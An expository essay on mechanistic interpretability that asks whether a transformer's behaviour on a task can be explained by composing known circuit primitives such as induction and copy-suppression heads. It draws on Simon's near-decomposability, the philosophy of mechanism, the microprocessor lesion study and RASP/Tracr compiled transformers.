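# Whether a language model's behaviour on a task can be explained as a combination of known building blocks

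## Known building blocks of transformer computation and what the question asks

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Almost all are transformers, which process every position in the text through the same stack of layers. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Nobody writes the procedure that the trained network uses to finish a sentence or answer a question. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure from the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network produces on a given input.

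Researchers repeatedly find the same small mechanisms in transformers. One continues a repeated pattern, another links a name to a fact about the person or thing named, and another lowers the probability of a word that has already appeared. A primitive is a mechanism of this kind that has a stated function and recurs across tasks, and composition is the way primitives feed into one another. The question is whether a catalogue of primitives could explain how a model performs a whole task, or whether each task involves structure of its own.

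The question matters in practice because a model performs indefinitely many tasks, and interpretability researchers have usually explained them one at a time. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes a most pessimistic case, in which the model uses a different mechanism for each task. A separate explanation for each task would then "leave us no better off" than having the full model. Together, the explanations would be about as long as a full description of the model, and finding some of them would not make the others easier to find. *AlgoTrace* (2025) lists as an open question whether reasoning models solve problems by composing general algorithmic primitives and reusing components across tasks.

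### What a transformer computes

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a running sum that every later part of the network reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and rescales the results into probabilities.

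Every component adds its output to a running sum, so an early layer's output stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it. For example, a head in layer 20 can directly use the output of a head in layer 2. The architecture therefore allows very many connections, and training determines which of them matter.

Each layer contains two sorts of component. Attention heads move information between positions, and a head's work splits into two separate calculations. Write x(i) for the residual-stream vector at position i. The head first computes a score for each position j up to and including i:

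score(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ · QK · x(j)

Here QK is a matrix fixed by training. The contribution of x(i) to this product goes by the name of the query, and the contribution of x(j) is the key. A softmax over the scores gives weights a(i, j) that sum to one, and a head "attends to" the positions with large weights. The head then adds the following to the residual stream at position i:

output(i) = Σⱼ a(i, j) · OV · x(j)

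OV is a second fixed matrix. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) describes the QK matrix as capturing where information comes from and the OV matrix as capturing what information moves.

The other component is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. It works on each position separately, passing the vector through a wide layer of simple non-linear units called neurons. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues said in 2021 that they had made much less progress in understanding them than in understanding attention. The field's known primitives have been skewed toward attention ever since.

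Superposition is a further complication. Researchers use "feature" for a direction in a model's activations that responds to some interpretable property, such as a word being plural. In superposition, a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. The pressure to do this is considerable. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the first half of a 50-layer transformer contains about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that two tasks that depend on different features inside the same MLP block will share that block, even if they have no step of the computation in common. Some researchers therefore study smaller units, either single neurons or features from a learned dictionary.

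### Circuits, ablation and patching

To find the parts behind a behaviour, researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses "circuit" to mean a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The paper studies GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and describes a circuit of 26 heads that completes a sentence with the right person's name. Several of the field's standard primitives come from this circuit.

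Ablation removes a part and measures what the model loses. The crudest version sets the part's output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, perhaps because later components rely on a part's average output as a constant offset. They switched to mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over comparable sentences. Their comparison sentences had three unrelated names, so the average kept the grammar but lost the information about which name occurs twice.

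A part can be important even if ablating it causes only a small loss, because other parts can take over its function. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that normally copy the name to the output, other heads that had contributed little began to copy it instead. Researchers call this self-repair.

Activation patching tests what information a part of the model carries, rather than whether the model needs that part. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used short passages about where people live. One says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city. They stored the model's activations on this passage, then ran the model on a second passage with different names and countries. They replaced only the stored activations at "France" with those at the matching country in the second passage,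 and asked the model about each person. In the LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, the answer for Alice changed to the new country's capital and the answer for Bob stayed the same. This shows that the activations at that one word carry the country that the model pairs with Alice. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, replaces only what one head passes to another, so it tests the connection between them.

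### Induction, worked by hand

The best-understood building block is induction. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, a model using induction predicts B after the next A. For example, given the sequence A B C D A, it predicts B as the sixth token. Induction takes two attention heads in different layers.

In an early layer, a previous-token head at each position attends one step back and copies that token's identity. The vector at position 2 then contains "B" and, in a separate set of directions, "preceded by A". In a later layer, the induction head at position 5 forms a query from the current token, A, and its QK matrix matches that query against the "preceded by" part of each key. Suppose a match scores 5 and anything else scores 0.

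| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Score for the query "A" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | 5 | 97.4% |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | D | preceded by C | 0 | 0.7% |
| 5 | A | preceded by D | 0 | 0.7% |

Nearly all the attention goes to position 2. The OV matrix copies the identity of the token there, so the head's output raises the logit of B. The procedure does not depend on what A and B are, so the pair of heads also works on sequences of random tokens that no training text contains. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses this to define an induction head as any head that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's probability.

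A transformer with one layer cannot do this. The key at position 2 contains B and nothing about what came before, so the score for attending from A to B can only reflect a fixed preference stored in the weights. Elhage and colleagues found that attention heads in one-layer models still copy, but imprecisely. A single head that favours both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also favour "keep … in bay", because the QK and OV matrices each handle only part of the phrase.

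Induction is thus a building block that is itself a composition of two attention heads. The first head's output enters the second head's key, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition, and neither head could perform induction alone. The connection is visible in the weights without running the model on any text. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those another head reads from. In a two-layer model and in GPT-2 Small, they found strong overlaps between the outputs of previous-token heads and the keys of induction heads. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how induction heads form during training. They proved that the weights of a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task stay within a 19-dimensional subspace. In their experiments, three of those dimensions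 accounted for the appearance of the induction head.

It is less clear how much of a model's behaviour induction explains. Models predict late tokens in a text better than early ones, and they can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Both abilities are called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in large models, through a fuzzy version of the rule in which the earlier pair only has to resemble the current one. Such a head could help translate a sentence word by word, by finding a foreign equivalent of A and raising the probability of an equivalent of whatever followed it. The researchers had strong causal evidence for small attention-only models, but rated their evidence for large models as correlational and of medium strength.

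Later ablations found that the two abilities depend most on different heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared removing induction heads with removing function-vector heads, whose outputs carry information about which task the prompt calls for. In all three models tested, removing induction heads did more damage to the advantage of late tokens over early ones, while removing function-vector heads did more damage to learning from examples in the prompt. Literal recall clearly depends on induction. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) measures the probability that a model, after recalling one item of a list, recalls the next. Removing 50 induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cut that probability from 0.98 to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads left it at 0.90. Models therefore use induction heavily, but the 2022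 proposal probably claimed too much for it.

### A short catalogue

Most of the other well-documented primitives are also attention heads. The first three in the table work together on the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

| Primitive | Function | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token head | Attends from a repeated token to its first occurrence and marks the repetition | The second "John" attends to the first |
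| Inhibition head | Changes the queries of mover heads so that they attend less to a marked token | Attention to "John" falls |
| Mover head | Attends to a candidate earlier in the text and copies it to the output | The logit of "Mary" rises |
| Binding | Ties an entity to its attribute so that a later question can retrieve the pair | "Where does Bob live?" yields "Bangkok" |
| Copy suppression | Lowers the logit of an earlier token that the model is about to repeat | After "All's fair in love and", "love" falls and "war" gains |
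| Successor head | Raises the logit of the next item in an ordered series | "Monday" yields "Tuesday" |

Copy suppression has the most complete evidence. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined one late head of GPT-2 Small on ordinary web text. Its weights showed that, for 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token lowers that token's logit enough to place it among the ten most reduced. For 95.7%, the head attends most strongly to whichever token the model is currently predicting. They then deleted everything the head does except these two operations, which preserved 76.9% of its effect, measured by how closely the model's output probabilities stayed to the unaltered ones. The same head also accounts for part of self-repair, because once ablation removes a head that copies a token too strongly, there is nothing left to suppress. Together with a similar head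 in the next layer, it explained 39% of the self-repair on the name-completion task.

The evidence for successor heads is mainly that they occur widely. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) counted a head as a successor head if it favoured the correct next item for more than half the items in a list of numbers, days, months, letters and similar series. They found such heads in several model families, in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The heads use a representation of order that is shared across the series. For example, one feature is active on "2", "32", "February" and "second".

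Binding, the linking of an entity to its attributes, turned out to involve several mechanisms. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds a marker, called a binding ID, to the vectors of each entity and its attribute, and answers a question by retrieving the attribute with the matching marker. They tested this on text that linked two people to two countries, with a question about each person's city. Swapping the countries' markers, but not the countries themselves, reduced accuracy on the two questions from 0.99 and 1.00 to 0.00 and 0.03, because the model now gave each person the other's city. When they also swapped the names' markers, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to 0.97 and 0.99. Using random vectors in place of the markers had almost no effect.

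That work used two pairs at a time. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used up to 20. They found that retrieval by a pair's place in the list, the accepted explanation for short lists, accounts for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle of longer ones. Nine models from three families compensated with two additional mechanisms. One looks for the group that contains the word in the question, and the other follows a direct pointer to the answer. An entry in the catalogue can evidently name a job that a model does in more than one way.

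### Three claims to keep apart

Saying that a model performs a task "by combining known primitives" involves three separate claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

The claim about parts is that every mechanism a task uses is in the catalogue. A mechanism that is needed for one task and used in no other would count against it. Feng and Steinhardt report a possible case, a question-answering task on which the model uses what they call direct binding instead of binding IDs. Adding each new mechanism to the catalogue would always save the claim, so the claim has content only if additions must recur in other tasks and the catalogue must grow more slowly than the number of tasks explained. The MLP blocks are a larger problem because the catalogue hardly mentions them. GPT-2 Small cannot complete names at all when all its MLP blocks after the first are removed.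 Even for induction, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the MLP block in the same layer as the top induction head hurt in-context copying at least as much as removing the head itself. The catalogue is therefore incomplete, but it is still unknown whether the missing entries are general-purpose or specific to single tasks, and the name-completion result does not distinguish between the two.

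The claim about combination is that the parts, together with general rules for connecting them, predict the behaviour. One such rule exists and is exact. When one head's output feeds only what a second head copies, the pair behaves like a single "virtual" head, whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. When the first head's output changes where the second one attends, as it does in induction, Elhage and colleagues found no such reduction. Evidence against the claim would be two tasks that use the same parts but connect them differently in ways no general rule predicts, or a prediction built from correct parts that fails on new inputs. A researcher would then know the parts but still have to work out how they connect for each task, a milder form of the worry Merullo and colleagues raised.

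Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a small success with binding. They combined their three mechanisms into one model that reproduced the language models' output probabilities with 95% agreement. But they had to measure how the mechanisms trade off at different positions in the list, which separate descriptions of the mechanisms would not have included. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue that this problem is general, and that without a formal framework nobody can objectively verify, compare or compose mechanistic explanations. They propose a consistency condition from category theory, the mathematics of how structures map onto one another. Interpreting the parts and then combining the interpretations must give the same result as combining the parts and interpreting the whole. Few papers that publish circuits include such a check.

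The constancy claim is that a part keeps the same function in every task. The copy-suppression head is the best evidence for it, since one description covers most of what that head does across ordinary text. However, McDougall and colleagues do not explain when the head acts strongly and when it acts weakly. Successor heads are evidence against the claim. In one model, Gould and colleagues found that about 38% of the successor head's improvement to prediction came from succession, which means predicting the next item in a series. Much of the rest came from other functions, including completing acronyms and predicting items further along in a series.

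A test of whether a component's function stays constant also has to define "function" in advance, because someone who picks the definition after seeing the result can support either answer. In the name-completion circuit, induction heads attend as they do elsewhere, to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. Later heads, however, use their output as a sign that a name has been repeated, not as a prediction of the next word. The induction heads' function is therefore unchanged if it is defined by where they attend, but new if it is defined by what their output does for the task.

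## When knowledge of the parts explains the whole

Judging whether known primitives explain a model's behaviour on a task requires a standard for when parts explain a whole. Biologists, economists and philosophers worked on such a standard for decades before transformers existed, and much of that work goes back to the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls a system complex if it has many parts that interact in a way that is not simple. Even someone who knows what every part does, and the laws by which the parts affect one another, may find it hard to work out what the whole will do. Simon thought this inference was possible in principle, and asked what kinds of structure make it manageable in practice.

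### Two watchmakers

Simon began with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who both build watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by customers' phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of those into a watch. When he takes a call, he loses only his work on the current subassembly. He therefore builds each watch in 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 short jobs instead of Tempus's single job of 1,000 steps.

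Suppose the chance of a call while either man adds a part is p = 0.01. The comparison then takes three steps:

- Tempus gets through an attempt with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about once in 23,000 tries. Hora finishes a subassembly with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about nine times in ten. Tempus therefore needs some 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes.
- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work on average and Hora about 5, a ratio of 20.
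- Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for every one that Tempus completes.

Multiplying gives 20,000 × 20 / 111, or about 3,600, which Simon rounded to 4,000. His shortcut overstates Hora's advantage because it counts only the five parts he loses in a failed attempt, although most of his attempts succeed and take all ten. The exact expected number of steps to place n parts in a row without a call is ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p. This gives about 2.3 million steps for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora's 111 jobs together, so Hora is roughly 2,000 times faster.

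Simon concluded that complex systems with stable intermediate parts are the ones that have time to evolve. He made a similar point about search with the example of a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each. Opening it by blind search takes 50 billion billion tries on average, but only 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting. Training a neural network is probably more like opening the clicking safe than like watchmaking. Induction lowers prediction error on any text that repeats itself, so it can form before the model can do any of the larger tasks that later use it. Reusable parts are therefore plausible in a language model, but they may not be separable, because training adjusts all the weights at once and nothing in the procedure keeps mechanisms separate.

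### Near-decomposability

For a system that already exists, Simon's more useful idea is near-decomposability. A system is nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The smallest version has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. The table gives the rate of heat flow between two cubicles, per hour and per degree of temperature difference.

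| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | ε | ε |
| A2 | 1 | – | ε | ε |
| B1 | ε | ε | – | 1 |
| B2 | ε | ε | 1 | – |

With these entries, a temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room fades at rate 2 + 2ε, and the difference between the two rooms' averages fades at rate 4ε. When ε = 0.01, the rates are 2.02 and 0.04, so temperatures even out about fifty times faster within each room than between the rooms.

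Suppose A1 starts at 40°, A2 at 20° and both cubicles of room B at 10°. If we ignore ε, we predict that room A will settle at 30° and room B will stay at 10°. After two hours this is nearly right, since the true averages are 29.2° and 10.8°. After 100 hours they are 20.2° and 19.8°, so the prediction misses that the two rooms approach the same temperature. Even with ε included, one thermometer per room is enough, rather than one per cubicle, because room A's average depends on room B only through B's average. Simon showed that something close to this holds for nearly decomposable systems in general. In the short run the parts behave almost independently, and in the long run each depends on the others only in aggregate.

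The simplification disappears as ε grows. At ε = 0.5 the two rates are 3 and 2, and at ε = 1 they are equal and the walls between the rooms make no difference. Many weak links can have the same effect as a few strong ones, so for the simplification to hold, the total coupling must be weak, not only the coupling between each pair. In a building with 100 such rooms, where every cubicle exchanges heat with every other, ε = 0.01 gives rates of 3.98 within rooms and 2 between them.

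A transformer has no long run of this kind, because each token passes through the layers once. The counterpart of ε is how much one group of components changes what another does. The residual stream allows so many connections that only measurement can show whether a trained model is nearly decomposable. Researchers who cut connections one at a time and discard those with small effects could also lose connections whose combined effect matters.

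Simon expected most systems in nature to be decomposable, but he admitted that the evidence could be biased. We may be unable to understand complex systems that aren't decomposable, so the ones we understand would be decomposable whether or not most systems are. In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's *The architecture of complexity*, the philosopher Paul Cilliers called the general assumption "a little optimistic". He argued that connections that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear, which makes their effects difficult to predict in any general way. The same bias applies to interpretability, since researchers publish the circuits they manage to isolate.

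### Parts, activities and organization

Near-decomposability is a condition for safely taking a system apart, but it doesn't provide a method. In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson drew two research strategies from the history of cell biology, genetics and cognitive neuroscience. Decomposition divides a system into components, by structure or by function. Localization assigns a particular function to a particular structure. In the name-completion circuit, for example, decomposition separates detecting the repeated name from copying the other one, and localization identifies the attention heads that perform each function.

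Bechtel and Richardson treated decomposition and localization as useful but fallible strategies. A researcher may divide a task into steps that the system never takes, or may credit a function to a structure that merely supplies something it needs. Both strategies are harder to apply when a part's behaviour depends on the state of everything around it. *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences* argues that most complex biological systems are like this, and that both strategies fail because of dependence on context and constraints from the whole. The thesis *Decomposing complexity* defends decomposition for biochemical pathways. It holds that near-decomposability, Simon's condition, is the wrong kind of modularity to require of them, so a system that lacks it might still be decomposed in some other useful way.

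Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes a stage after localization called recomposition, in which researchers assemble what they know about the parts into a working model. This checks in practice whether the parts are sufficient, which localization alone does not test. Rabiza cites work at OpenAI by Cammarata and colleagues, who set out to turn a curve-detecting circuit in an image classifier into an explicit algorithm and then build that algorithm into a new network from scratch.

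How much the organization of the parts matters depends on which property of the whole one wants to explain. *Aggregativity* (Wimsatt, 1997) describes the extreme case, in which organization does not matter at all. A property is aggregative if it is nothing more than the sum of what the parts contribute, which requires four conditions: rearranging the parts or swapping in equivalents leaves the property unchanged; adding or removing parts changes only its amount; dividing the system differently and reassembling it makes no difference; and the parts neither reinforce nor inhibit one another. The weight of Hora's watch meets all four conditions. Its timekeeping does not, because that depends on which gear drives which. Wimsatt calls such properties emergent, but he holds that the parts can still explain them if the explanation includes how the parts fit together.

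Transformers have properties of both kinds. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their direct contributions to a logit approximately add up. Their importance to a task does not add up in the same way, because self-repair can hide much of what a removed head did. In later work, Wimsatt warned that people easily overestimate how aggregative a system is, for example by assuming that what holds for one way of dividing it holds for another. He added that evolved systems may need several complementary decompositions.

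In the philosopher Carl Craver's account of mechanisms, a complete explanation includes the phenomenon, the parts, the activity of each part, and the organization that connects them. His diagram, which Rabiza reproduces, shows the phenomenon at the top, as a system doing something, and the rest below it. An explanation that leaves out the activities relies on what Craver calls filler terms. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) collects examples from neuroscience, such as the claim that a circuit "is involved in" a behaviour. Such a claim restates an experimental result without explaining what the circuit does.

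Leaving out how the parts are organized is just as serious, because even a correct list of parts is then an incomplete explanation. Suppose one part of a system doubles a number and another adds three. An input of 5 yields 13 if the doubling comes first and 16 if the addition does, though the parts are the same. With eight different operations and chains of four steps, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible chains, and knowing exactly what each operation does is not enough to tell which chain the system uses. Induction likewise depends on the connection between its two heads.

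### A chip whose design is known

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether standard neuroscience methods could recover the organization of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles that engineers already understand. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the registers and arithmetic circuits that carry it out. The arithmetic circuits contain adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A satisfying analysis would have found this hierarchy. Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) had already illustrated the problem with a thought experiment in which a neuropsychologist studies computers damaged by hammer blows and learns that the video card is necessary for video, but not how a computer works.

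Jonas and Kording used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the chip and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and recorded whether the chip still drew a game's first frame. The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.

| Games that failed when one transistor was disabled | Number of transistors |
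|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The chip has no Donkey Kong transistors, although someone who did not know the design might conclude that it has some. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, which one game happens to need while starting up and another does not. Everything specific to Donkey Kong is in the program that the chip reads from memory. This matters for the search for task-specific structure in language models, because nearly 10% of the 1,946 transistors whose loss broke something appeared to serve a single task, even though no transistor on the chip does.

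Other methods also found real patterns without uncovering the design. The activity of some transistors tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although those Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test of which regions influence which others correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A third method compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Nobody could reconstruct the chip's cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions from these findings.

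### Replies to the study

One objection is that a brain is not a processor. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) mentions this criticism but still recommends testing methods on systems whose workings are fully known. Jonas and Kording listed differences between the two and argued that many of them should make the chip easier to analyse. The objection is even weaker for language models, because researchers can read and change every number in one. Language models also differ from the chip in a way that favours interpretability. A game's program is stored outside the chip, whereas a model's weights contain both the general machinery and much of whatever serves as the program. Experiments on the weights can therefore reach things that no lesion to the chip could have.

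Krakauer and colleagues objected to the experiment itself, arguing that ten seconds of a game nobody is playing is hardly behaviour and that the study tested no hypothesis about what the chip has to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study the game, including how shapes move, how the score changes and how the picture responds to the joystick, and then ask which parts of the chip meet those needs. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) makes the related argument that the study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of which structures perform which computations.

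Jonas and Kording had conceded much of this. They wrote that if they had known processors contain adders, they could have looked for them, and that lesions would have been more informative if they could have controlled exactly which code was running. Interpretability researchers have both advantages to some degree. They know from the catalogue of primitives what to look for, and they can write prompts that differ in a single respect, as in the name-completion experiments. But a researcher who uses the catalogue to search only for known mechanisms will tend to find them and may not notice anything else.

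Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, responded by defining successful reverse engineering. Under their definition, someone must be able to describe a system in few bits and use the description to find a smallest set of changes that would give the system some other desired behaviour. Requiring a short description excludes a full simulation, which Jonas and Kording had from the start but which had not given them understanding. Requiring that the description be usable for finding changes excludes a summary that reproduces the outputs but misrepresents how the system computes them. Gurushankar and Grover proved that no algorithm can solve every problem of this kind, though they solved several small cases.

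### The case for borrowing from philosophy

Most of the ideas above come from outside machine learning. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability researchers should use them more. These researchers already look for mechanisms in the philosophers' sense, but they often assume that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists rarely assume this about an organism, which they may study as organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They also want researchers to use behaviour more fully as evidence, for example by studying where a model fails and which algorithm would fail in the same way.

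One objection to the proposal by Williams and colleagues is that interpretability researchers can do their own philosophy. They grant that researchers sometimes do, but warn that they may reinvent distinctions that philosophers worked out long ago. Another objection is that philosophy has no record of helping. They respond by citing research on whether models can introspect and work on causal abstraction, a formal way to relate high-level and low-level descriptions of a network, both of which draw on philosophy. Elsewhere they discuss experiments in which researchers claimed to read a model's beliefs from its activations. Philosophers showed that the methods failed to generalize, and argued that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and tested whether the states they had found affected the model's output. This is a good example of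 criticism that changed an experiment, but it concerns what models represent rather than how their behaviour decomposes into parts. The main evidence on decomposition is that work on causal abstraction cites philosophical theories of causation. This shows that philosophy influenced the work, but not that engineers would have done worse on their own.

A more serious difficulty is that researchers may be able to divide a model in several legitimate ways. A mechanism could then be shared between tasks under one division and specific to a single task under another, which seems to make the question about primitives unanswerable. Resolving this requires a way to compare divisions, and one candidate is the length of the description that each allows.

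### Counting the length of an explanation

Simon gave the example of an array of 64 letters made up of sixteen two-by-two blocks, with only four different kinds of block among them. Four definitions describe these four kinds, two more combine them into larger blocks, and a seventh describes the whole array. Each definition uses five symbols, so the full description takes 35 symbols instead of 64. If all sixteen blocks had been different, this method would not have saved any symbols.

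The same comparison works for the tasks of a language model. Suppose a catalogue contains m primitives and each takes c lines to describe. Researchers want to explain T tasks, and each task uses k parts. Let w be the number of lines needed to describe how the parts of one task connect. Let s be the number of extra lines for anything the catalogue does not cover, whether a part that is missing from it or a listed part that acts differently in this task. The total lengths are:

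with a shared catalogue: m·c + T·(w + s)

with a separate description for each task: T·(k·c + w)

The numbers in the next table are invented for illustration. The catalogue has 20 primitives of 50 lines each, or 1,000 lines in all, and each task uses six parts.

| Invented case | w | s | 10 tasks: shared / separate | 100 tasks: shared / separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parts in the catalogue, simple wiring | 30 | 0 | 1,300 / 3,300 | 4,000 / 33,000 |
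| Four of the six parts specific to the task | 30 | 200 | 3,300 / 3,300 | 24,000 / 33,000 |
| All parts in the catalogue, complicated wiring | 300 | 0 | 4,000 / 6,000 | 31,000 / 60,000 |

With simple wiring, the shared explanation is shorter than the separate ones from the fourth task on, and over 100 tasks it is about an eighth as long. If most of each task's parts are its own, the catalogue does not shorten the explanation of ten tasks. In the last row, the catalogue is complete and correct, but the shared explanation is still more than half as long as the separate ones because each task's wiring has to be worked out anew. As T grows, the length of the catalogue itself becomes negligible, and the ratio of the shared length to the separate length approaches (w + s)/(k·c + w). The question about primitives is then how small that ratio is for a real model, and whether it stays small when researchers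 add tasks that they did not use to build the catalogue.

Describing the connections between parts could easily take more space than describing the parts. If parts act in a fixed order, six of them allow 15 possible connections, and 26 parts, the number of heads in the name-completion circuit, allow up to 325. The description can still be short if few of those connections matter, because it can omit the rest. Simon called the idea that few connections matter the "empty world hypothesis". It restates near-decomposability as a claim about description length.

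The comparison is fair only if the descriptions are equally accurate. Leaving out weak connections always shortens a description, just as ignoring ε simplifies the building, but the resulting error may appear only on inputs nobody has tried. Gurushankar and Grover's requirement suggests testing a description by using it to choose a small change to the model and checking whether the change has the predicted effect. A short description that keeps passing such tests is good evidence that tasks share their parts and that the wiring is simple. A long description is weaker evidence of the opposite, because a better catalogue might shorten it and no general procedure can find the shortest description of a system.

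## Transformers compiled from programs and programs recovered from transformers

Jonas and Kording could tell that their methods had missed the microprocessor's design because engineers already knew how it worked. Researchers who study a trained transformer seldom have a known design to check their explanation against. They can create one by writing a program and building a transformer that runs it. Recently, they have also recovered programs from trained transformers. Programs are useful for explaining behaviour as a combination of building blocks because each line gives an operation and the earlier results it uses, which shows both the blocks and how they combine.

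### A language that mirrors the transformer

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the components of a transformer. A program starts from two sequences, the tokens and their positions, and computes further sequences of the same length. It has three main kinds of operation:

- An element-wise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP block does.
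- "Select" compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that satisfy a condition. This corresponds to an attention pattern.
- "Aggregate" averages a value over the positions that "select" has marked, as an attention head does when it divides its attention evenly among them.

A token histogram, which gives the number of times each token occurs in the input, takes two lines:

```
same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
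hist = selector_width(same)
```

The first line marks, for each position, every position that holds the same token. The second counts the marks. If each letter is a token, the word "hello" gives:

| | h | e | l | l | o | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| e | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| l | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| l | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

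Attention computes averages, so it cannot count directly. The usual workaround is to put a marker at the start of the text and have every position select the marker as well as its matches. In a word with two l's, each "l" then selects three positions, and the marker receives a third of the attention. An MLP block can take the reciprocal of that share, which is 3, and subtract one for the marker to get the count of 2.

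RASP also has a transformer's limitations. A program can't repeat a step until some condition holds, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Similarly, "select" can only compare two positions at a time. Any program therefore gives an upper limit on the number of heads and layers a transformer needs for the task.

Training may not find the program that a person would write. Weiss and colleagues trained a small transformer on a harder version of the histogram task, to match both the right answers and their program's attention patterns. It reached 99.9% accuracy with attention patterns much like the program's. This shows that a transformer can learn the program, but not that it would do so from the answers alone. In models that they trained only on the answers, the resemblance varied. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) points out that the patterns matched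 only partially for string reversal.

### Models with a known answer

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "x a c x", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Tracr first converts the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each one can produce. It then translates the operations one by one. Here, the test for whether a token is "x" becomes an MLP block, and the averaging over earlier positions becomes an attention head. Tracr assigns these blocks to layers in an order that respects their dependencies, gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and writes out the weight matrices. The finished model's residual stream has 14 dimensions, with 12 for the input, one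 for the test result, and one for the running fraction.

Researchers can apply an interpretability method to this model and check whether the method finds those two steps and the connection between them. The chip allowed a similar check, but Tracr's models have the same architecture as the networks researchers want to understand, and anyone can compile a new model from a different program.

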